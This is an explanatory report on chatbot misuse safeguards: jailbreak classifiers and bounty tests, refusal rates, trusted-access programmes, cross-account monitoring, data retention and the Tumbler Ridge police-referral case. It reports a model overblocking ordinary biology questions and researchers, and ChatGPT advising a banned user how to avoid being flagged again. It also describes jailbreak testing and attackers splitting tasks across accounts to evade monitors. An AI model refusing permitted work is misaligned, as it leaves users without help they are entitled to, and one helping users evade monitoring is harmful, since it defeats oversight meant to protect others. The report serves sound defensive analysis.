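Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the refusal rate on longer harmless conversations in WildChat could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. That limit is a judgment, and people with different concerns could set it differently. Someone who thought a pandemic was likely would accept more refusals, while someone who ran a hospital might accept fewer.

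### Can people break them?

To test the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the defence worked, and usually got one more try after learning which of their answers had counted as successful.

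None of the 113 submissions contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine contained answers to more than six at that level of detail. At full detail, nobody got answers to more than six, even across all their submissions. One submission had seemed to succeed, but only because a bug let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged it.

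The prototype's result was strong, but the system was too restrictive for most people to use, refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. But it covered only chemical weapons, and the evidence for its strength came from automated attacks, of which it blocked more than 95 percent, compared with 14 percent for refusal training alone.

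People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict system, but the figure of 0.38 percent of conversations blocked comes from the improved system. Those attacks therefore don't show how well the improved system resists misuse. A version of the improved system that covered all CBRN weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 percent.

Focusing defenses on universal jailbreaks makes sense if the worry is novices. A novice needs help with many steps and usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works only sometimes is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

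That figure overstates the protection against real attackers, who can look up a missing step elsewhere. It is also of little use for judging the risk from trained scientists. A virologist stuck on one problem needs one good answer and can probably recognise it. By that standard, a jailbreak that answered five of the ten questions could be a serious failure of the safeguards, even though it didn't win the full prize.

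### The 2026 successor

Further testing found weaknesses in classifiers that judged requests and answers separately. Some answers look harmless alone but are plainly dangerous when read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together as the answer appears. In the version they tested, it did the work of both old classifiers.

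The new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the two it replaced. To save money, the researchers first screened traffic with a cheaper classifier, which passed on only about 10 percent of it. Frequent false alarms from the cheaper classifier are acceptable because a flag only sends traffic to the new classifier for a closer check.

The final version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts a probe in front instead. A probe of this kind needs roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computation of even a small separate language model. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to trigger it, and it escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines their raw scores:

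final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Combining the probe with the other classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The scores of two separate language models were more closely correlated. The probe reads the chatbot's activations instead of just the text, which may be why it picks up signals that the other classifier misses.

The next table compares the four systems. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Costs are relative to that of the oldest system.

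| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive and hard to dispute, but the improvement in blocking jailbreaks is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found three to four serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight in nearly a million attempts. That is less than half the old rate and is better evidence that reading the two texts together helps. However, the prizes and questions changed between some rounds, and testers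 vary in skill.

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got the version with two language models to answer every question in full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the most capable attackers would fail too. The final system, which uses probes, may be stronger, or the same experts may not have tested it yet.

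The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of real traffic, so it is a better estimate than the one from the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations. At that rate, the hypothetical service that gives ten billion answers a month would still block five million of them.

### How the big companies protect their models

Anthropic said in September 2025 that its first deployed classifiers covered a narrow class of weapons-related information and applied only to the Claude Opus 4 family. By June 2026, the company no longer considered such a narrow filter adequate. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it gave two reasons for extending coverage to most of biology and chemistry: well-resourced actors might seek help with very risky research, and the new models were better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable's class beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would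 affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model answers it and the user sees a notice about the switch. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Claude Opus 5. Falling back instead of refusing makes false alarms much less annoying, since a student who asks about cells still gets an answer.

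It also means that the protection depends on how limited the weaker model, Opus 5, is. In one of Anthropic's five cases, Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application on a smallpox-related virus for a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that Opus 5 lacks Fable's biological ability and can't help a malicious user as much. That may be true, but Opus 5 could still help a trained scientist quite a lot.

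OpenAI has also used two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute to examine the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that disguising a request doesn't help an attacker at the first stage if the conversation is still recognisably about biology. However, the second stage presumably has to examine many harmless conversations, such as students' questions about homework.

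Google's assurance to the New York Times about its newest models covered particular requests, so it doesn't show how the models respond to new requests.

Independent evidence is less reassuring than the companies' own. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had tested leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found none fully resistant. OpenAI had rated its newer GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, so at least one company was relying on safeguards because it thought the model might be dangerous without them.

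When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also reported results from outside tests. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Those tests concerned hacking, so good results don't show that the biology classifiers are equally strong.

### Blocked biologists

At launch, Fable's safeguards switched models in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. That rate is much higher than 0.05 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of requests. Fable's classifiers also covered hacking and attempts to copy the model.

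Users were angry that Anthropic's Fable model blocked harmless requests. It wouldn't explain mitochondria, a standard topic in school biology, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said he couldn't even say "hello" to it, and suspected that the system was reacting to the biology in his earlier chats. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, said the company's restrictions had met with "uniform disdain", although much of it concerned separate limits on AI development. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the model a major step forward but its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

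The complaints resumed in July, when Fable returned after a government export order had taken it offline. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* describes screenshots of blocked questions about caterpillars and cancer research. People post absurd refusals, not normal answers, so the screenshots can't show how common the refusals were. But they are compatible with Anthropic's figure, because if only a few users in 100 ask about biology, a model can block nearly all their questions and still leave 95 percent of sessions untouched.

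The same problem affects the much lower refusal rates of the earlier classifiers. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a professional virologist or toxicologist, and all refusals fall on this group. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent would then block half of their requests. Actual refusals are surely less concentrated, but Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry.

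A wrong refusal can also do harm. According to Constantin, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Scientists trying to contain an outbreak have to ask about transmission and lethality, and they may need an answer that day. This is probably the strongest argument against treating refusals as nearly harmless.

Anthropic argues that a broad filter let it release Fable weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. The argument is fairly good, because a biologist who got an answer from Opus was no worse off than before the launch, while programmers and lawyers got a better model. But it justifies a broad filter only as a temporary measure. Anthropic did treat the filter as temporary, and on 7 August 2026 it announced new classifiers that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.

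Anthropic divides biology requests into clearly harmful ones, dual-use ones, a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless, and clearly harmless ones. The old classifier blocked a very wide margin. To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The new classifier allows much more of the margin, including questions about lab results and symptoms, but it still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

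Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use requests. Without a published miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much safety the company gave up for the 85 percent. It may have given up very little, because a classifier that has learned to tell a blood test from a bioweapon can be both more lenient and more accurate.

### Trusted access

Better classifiers can't help much when a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same request. The company then needs to know something about the person, which it tries to learn through trusted access. Researchers prove who they are and where they work, and the company loosens the restrictions on their accounts.

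Anthropic promised such a programme for biology when it launched Fable. It planned to start with a small number of researchers from various life science organisations, who would use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its hacking safeguards still on. In August, Anthropic said it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, while other biologists were still limited to Opus models. In September, Anthropic wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

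The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that are "more permissive" for biology but still in place. This is a sensible compromise, because few vaccine researchers need help with every kind of dangerous request. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that quotes Anthropic's documents, describes the programme as invite-only.

One estimate of the risk seems to support trusted access. Righetti estimated that about 0.3 in every million laboratory biology PhDs would try to cause an epidemic in a given year. If a company gave 10,000 of them access, it could expect less than one such attempt every 300 years, assuming that vetted researchers are no more dangerous than their colleagues. Those 10,000 people might also do a lot of useful medical research.

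But the estimate leaves out states, which have laboratories, scientists and official letterheads and would pass many of the checks that stop an amateur. An identity check can confirm that someone is a virologist at a real institute, but not what the institute will do with the results. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's cases and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters might both have passed such a check.

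Vetting can also fail when someone other than the vetted person uses the account. The users in all five of Anthropic's cases hid their identity or location to some degree, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, and a reseller was behind one of the accounts. A verified account with loosened safeguards would be worth much more to users like these than an ordinary one, so thieves and resellers would have more reason to go after it.

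Approving groups creates a further gap. Under Anthropic's separate support plan for scientists, the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its other researchers. This is convenient, and wrongly admitting someone does little harm when the benefit is a discount. If a programme for dangerous biology worked the same way, one careful check of a laboratory head could admit 20 people the company knew nothing about.

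A company can verify a professor at a famous American university more easily than a graduate student in Nairobi or a doctor at a small clinic, and Anthropic doesn't serve some countries at all. Invite-only access that favours well-known institutions may be safer, but it would slow down some of the people closest to the next outbreak.

### What a low success rate is worth

The rate of one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not how often the safeguards fail after someone has found one. The attempts weren't independent, because people learned from their failures, and the person who found the jailbreak had worked for about 30 hours. With it, he could get answers to most of the test questions, and he or anyone he told could use it again until the company fixed it.

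The hours of effort needed to find a jailbreak are a better measure of the protection. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, this means with 95 percent confidence that such testers would need at least about 580 hours on average to find one. Four people working full-time could put in that many hours in less than a month. Needing that much work would stop an impulsive loner but probably not a state.

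The calculation may understate how well the safeguards work, for two reasons. Testers had a grader to tell them whether their answers were good enough, whereas a novice would have to judge that alone. Jailbreaks can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science exam fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32 percent with another. With four options per question, guessing would score 25 percent, so a novice who used the second attack would get advice not much better than chance. The researchers warn, however, that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that do less damage to the answers.

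An attacker can also give up on the best-protected chatbot and try another. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that one user in Anthropic's cases did this. In that case, one company's safeguards deny the attacker only the extra help its model would give over the best model they can still use, which may be an open-weight model with no monitoring.

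Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. This seems the right standard for judging these safeguards, and it means the number of attempts also matters because repeated attempts can expose an attacker. The testers made nearly two attempts a minute for 1,736 hours, and a real attacker who needed even a small fraction of that would have many requests blocked. The company could use those requests to detect the attack only if it connected them with each other.

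## What can monitoring across conversations and accounts add?

A company that connects related requests can notice a plan that no single message reveals, and can stop a user who has already received a dangerous answer. In a May 2026 test on cyberattacks, this monitoring roughly halved false alarms at the same recall. But harmful conversations were far more common in the test than in ordinary use, and the method requires storing a great many innocent people's conversations.

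### Why a series can reveal more than one message

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives several examples, including a user in Russia who asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are ordinary office tasks. Together, the requests showed that the user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers and hiding the destination from European exporters. In another case, an app studio used Claude to write messages for more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that promised real ones. Each exchange looked like normal role-play, and the fraud could be detected only by looking beyond the exchange itself.

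A simple calculation shows how much a series might add. Suppose that one user in a million is dangerous, and that a certain kind of request is five times as likely to come from a dangerous user as from an innocent one. If each request is independent evidence, then

odds after n requests = odds before × 5ⁿ.

One such request raises the probability that the user is dangerous to only five in a million. Eight raise it to about 28 percent, and ten to about 91 percent. A series of requests could therefore show that a user is probably dangerous, even though such users are very rare and each request is weak evidence.

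A user's requests are seldom independent of one another. A novelist who asks one question for a poisoning scene will probably ask nine more, so the tenth adds hardly any evidence against her. A long series helps most when the later messages contain something new, such as the name of a real school or a question about a delivery.

Monitoring also needs time to work. A biological project takes months, so a company that notices it in the third week may still block most of the help its chatbot would have given. Human review would have been too slow to stop ChatGPT from answering the Florida State gunman's last-minute question about his weapon.

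### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe parts of their process. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises copies of known files.
2. A model summarises what it finds. Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, so that reviewers can see the overall pattern and decide what to read first. It developed this method to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.
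3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find that the user broke the rules.
4. The company acts. It can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. Anthropic, for instance, built an option to switch off the computer feature for accounts that show signs of misuse.
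5. The company looks for the user's other accounts. OpenAI says it may ban those too and try to stop the person from opening new ones.
6. The user can appeal.

In a few serious cases OpenAI investigates further, and it may then make a referral to the police.

Linking accounts makes bans more effective, because banned users come back under other accounts. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. The operator of the platform in Anthropic's first biological case was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks of being banned. Anthropic is still banning accounts as it finds them, which suggests that bans mostly just delay a determined group.

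Linking accounts can also catch a lot of harmless activity. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine is easy to defend when the ninth was being used to train drones to pick out people, but it would be harder to defend if the link were a shared office or a family computer and the suspicion were weaker.

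A company can also warn its competitors, as Anthropic did in its first biological case. In the dating case, models from different companies were used for different tasks, and Anthropic gave each provider the details that concerned it. Companies seem to share these warnings case by case. A permanent shared list of suspects would catch more people who move from one chatbot to another, but a novelist whom one company misjudged might lose access to all the companies' chatbots.

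Activity spread over unconnected accounts or companies weakens this kind of monitoring, because nobody sees enough of it in one place.

### What the companies publish

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, so bans rose nearly eightfold.

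Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve and for breaking its terms of service, so the 11.4 million figure doesn't measure how many people are dangerous or show that dangerous use is growing. Anthropic gives no breakdown by type of harm, so the number of bans related to weapons could be in the dozens or the tens of thousands.

The appeals allow a rough estimate of how many bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic judged each appeal correctly, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or about 0.4 percent of the total. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal but many won't bother.

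OpenAI publishes less. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists the company's detection methods and the penalties it can impose, without any counts. OpenAI has told ChatGPT users that it bans accounts for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances", but outsiders can't check that without knowing how many accounts it has banned.

Neither set of figures includes the number of flags, the number of conversations employees read, or the share of flags that are correct. The companies presumably have at least a rough estimate of that share, which is the precision of the whole system. Publishing it for violence and for biological weapons would not help an attacker much, and it would let outsiders judge whether reviewers mostly read dangerous conversations or innocent ones.

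### A test of stateful monitoring

The summaries and human reviews described above can take hours or days. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to connect related requests quickly enough to refuse the next one. Their system works as follows:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that sees only the current conversation, scores each new request from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
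2. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing groups of requests from all users. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, or if the new request is very suspicious by itself, a second judge reads the request together with the related ones.
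5. The second judge allows or refuses the request.

As an invented example, suppose that the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and that a group's five highest scores trigger the second judge if they total more than 1.5. If five accounts each sent one request that scored 0.4, the standard monitor would allow all five, but their total of 2.0 would trigger the second judge.

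Comparing a request with a limited number of groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Only a small share of requests go to the second judge, and the researchers report a negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

To test the system, Brown and colleagues simulated attackers who divided cybersecurity tasks among separate accounts. They mixed these conversations with harmless ones, many about programming. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the system refused anything in it.

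| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison and caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. Earlier detection matters because an attack caught at its last step has already done most of its damage.

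The improvement is much less useful against very rare misuse. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a false-positive rate of 4.30 percent means about four wrongly interrupted conversations for every harmful one. If one conversation in a million were harmful, the same rate would mean about 43,000. The imaginary service with two billion conversations a month would wrongly interrupt 86 million. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage over the standard monitor narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

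A real company would set much stricter thresholds for flagging conversations. Anthropic's classifiers refuse about 0.05 percent of traffic, and the study doesn't show how many attacks a stateful monitor would still catch at that rate. But the study's harmless programming conversations were probably harder to tell from cyberattacks than a typical chat about homework, so the false-positive rate might be lower in ordinary use. A company could also send the second judge's findings to a human reviewer instead of refusing the request, which would make mistakes less annoying for users.

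Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores. People who look for a jailbreak tend to try variations of the same idea, even from different accounts, and the monitor unexpectedly flagged them more often as related attempts built up. Someone who spends hundreds of hours finding a universal jailbreak would therefore leave many failed attempts for the monitor to connect. Brown and colleagues caution that somebody who works very hard to hide what they are doing can still get part of a task done.

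These results may not carry over to biology. The steps of a cyberattack often concern the same piece of software, which helps the system group them. Requests about a virus would also be easy to group, but the group would include vaccine researchers, students and, after an outbreak made the news, thousands of worried people. Adding up many mildly suspicious scores could then make a group of innocent people look like a conspiracy. An early version of the monitor had a related fault. It kept ambiguous examples for too long and raised too many false alarms.

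### Who keeps the conversations?

A company can't compare new requests with earlier ones that it has deleted. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests through its programming interface for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Both companies have also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which the provider deletes each exchange after processing it. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have a legal duty to keep their records from outsiders.

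On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that data from its strongest models be kept for 30 days, even for customers with such arrangements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

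Anthropic's first biological case supports its argument for retention. The platform that served virologists used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of their requests, and some of its customers kept reaching Claude that way after the bans. But 30 days is short compared with a year-long project. Keeping data longer would make slow projects easier to find, but also expose more innocent people's conversations to theft, subpoenas and curious employees.

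Business customers objected, and OpenAI offered them an alternative in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

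Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems still analyse recent traffic, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage. The customer's own staff receive and review the alerts, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the alerts or the traffic. Eligible customers can use Fable without data retention until the new system is ready.

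These designs protect privacy well and should work against a rogue employee or a thief who has stolen a bank's password. They work less well if the customer itself is malicious. Reviewing its own alerts would not stop an institute that was secretly developing a weapon. OpenAI can act on an alert about such a customer, but it would have to do so without reading the conversation, and because misuse is rare, most alerts are probably wrong. OpenAI also reserves the right to retain and read flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or go elsewhere.

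Ordinary users have no such choice. OpenAI offers its zero-retention promise to eligible business customers, while people who tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages have to trust the company's internal rules. One safety argument for this difference is that the attackers who have used chatbots so far mostly acted alone, and such a person is unlikely to be operating through a bank. But bargaining power may also explain it, since the banks had lawyers and large contracts, and more than 100 business customers helped Anthropic design its new system.

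### Privacy and people who need help

OpenAI says it balances safety against privacy and other civil liberties, and consults civil-liberties experts. It also limits what reviewers can see and holds them to confidentiality rules. Civil-liberties groups have usually objected to an earlier step, storing everyone's records to catch a few people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, made this objection to proposals that would have forced internet providers to keep records about their customers. Once such records exist, somebody can steal them, and governments can demand them for unrelated purposes.

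The objection applies at least as strongly to chatbots, because a conversation reveals more than a list of websites does. Anthropic, which otherwise limits training on users' conversations, has reserved the right to use flagged ones to train its detection systems. This is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but it means the company may keep and study an innocent user's most easily misunderstood conversation.

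Monitoring may also frighten away people who need help. Somebody who has violent thoughts and doesn't want to act on them might confide in a chatbot because no human is listening. If he learns that a reviewer may read the conversation and call the police, he may say nothing, and the chatbot can't encourage him to see a doctor. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI does not automatically refer some cases to the police, apparently those that involve self-harm, so the company seems to recognise the problem. Nobody appears to have measured how many people monitoring deters, or how many of them would have been dangerous. The same fear presumably deters some would-be attackers from asking for help with a plan.

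Companies can learn some things without looking at individuals. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to find patterns in how people use Claude. Clio leaves out private details and reports only on groups above a minimum size, and Anthropic's employees never see the underlying conversations. A tool like this could show that questions about a certain poison had tripled since a new model came out, or that a classifier was blocking a lot of nurses. It can't find one dangerous user in a million, because the minimum group size that protects users' privacy also hides that user.

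## When should a company report a user to the police?

A company should probably report a user when trained reviewers find a credible plan to hurt other people, even if no attack seems imminent. OpenAI applied a stricter standard in 2025 and did not report the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A much looser standard could get tens of thousands of harmless people reported to the police. American law mostly leaves the choice to the companies.

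### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in northern British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations and about a dozen employees examined them, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to tell the Canadian police. Others doubted that the case met the standard for a referral. OpenAI's leaders decided not to refer the case to the police, and the company banned the account.

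OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the user and decided not to refer them to police. A spokeswoman said that a referral would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company has said much less about its internal debate, and other descriptions of that debate differ. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account found the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The mother of a wounded girl has said that 12 employees did so. The Journal reported that about 12 people took part in the debate and only some of them favoured a report.

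The content of the conversations matters more than the number of worried employees. According to Global News, Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall. If that is right, she had named a place, which makes it harder to argue that there was no credible threat, although people also set violent fantasies in real places.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter’s Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it only after the police had named her as the attacker. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again when she used this account. The ban had shown her that she was being monitored, but the people around her had received no warning.

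On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. In a letter to the Canadian government, it promised to change its threshold for reporting users to the police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and set up direct contacts with Canadian authorities. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, said the company would have referred the first account to the police under the new rules. In April, Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

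### Would a report have prevented the shooting?

The police already knew that Van Rootselaar was troubled. Officers had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns from it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that they had also been there after she started a fire while on drugs. She had made a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting at a mall.

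A report from OpenAI might therefore have led only to one more visit, and officers probably would not have watched her for the eight months between the ban and the attack. But the police knew about the guns and apparently had not seen the violent conversations that OpenAI had read. Knowing about both is much more alarming than knowing about either alone, and might have persuaded someone to keep guns out of the house. OpenAI presumably did not know about the guns, which is a good reason for companies to make referrals even when they are unsure.

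OpenAI's lawyers emphasise that there was little warning later. They say the account's use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district put the full history at more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides are evidently counting different things. Even if the lawyers are right about the school, an attacker could use a chatbot without mentioning where she plans to attack.

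### Where the lawsuits stand

The first family to sue filed in British Columbia in March 2026, then dropped the case to sue in California. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the family's lawyers said they made the move because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and because in most cases the families of wrongfully killed children can't recover anything under the province's compensation law.

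Seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 April, and students and teachers who had witnessed the attack were filing another 30 suits in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then announced its own suit on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). There are now 41 suits, including the local school district's.

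The families' claims include negligence and product liability. They also allege that OpenAI had a motive for not warning the RCMP. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* quotes their argument that one warning would have set a precedent, after which OpenAI would have needed a whole team to report its users and the public would have learned how often those users discussed violence. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has said publicly that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting.

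Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss all 41 suits. As in the Florida suits, it argues that it had no duty to warn anyone and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

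Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether to move the cases to Canada. She also ordered the shooter's chat logs unsealed on 8 December, with weapon-making instructions and some people's names removed. The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a warning, and its decision could affect every company that reads alarming conversations.

### What the companies do now

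In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*). That distinction is hard to apply to people who may be planning both murder and suicide.

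OpenAI's April 2026 policy still refers to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company now says its criteria are flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, the means or the timing. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. An outsider could easily miss the change because the wording is so close to the old standard, but OpenAI says that under the new rules it would have reported Van Rootselaar to the police.

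The number of referrals is better evidence that something changed. OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to discuss about ten cases and work out when to call the police. Investigators wanted to call them far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 25 times the old rate. But 200 referrals is only about one for every 4.5 million people who use ChatGPT in a week.

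OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't published how many led to an arrest or how many concerned harmless people. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those figures.

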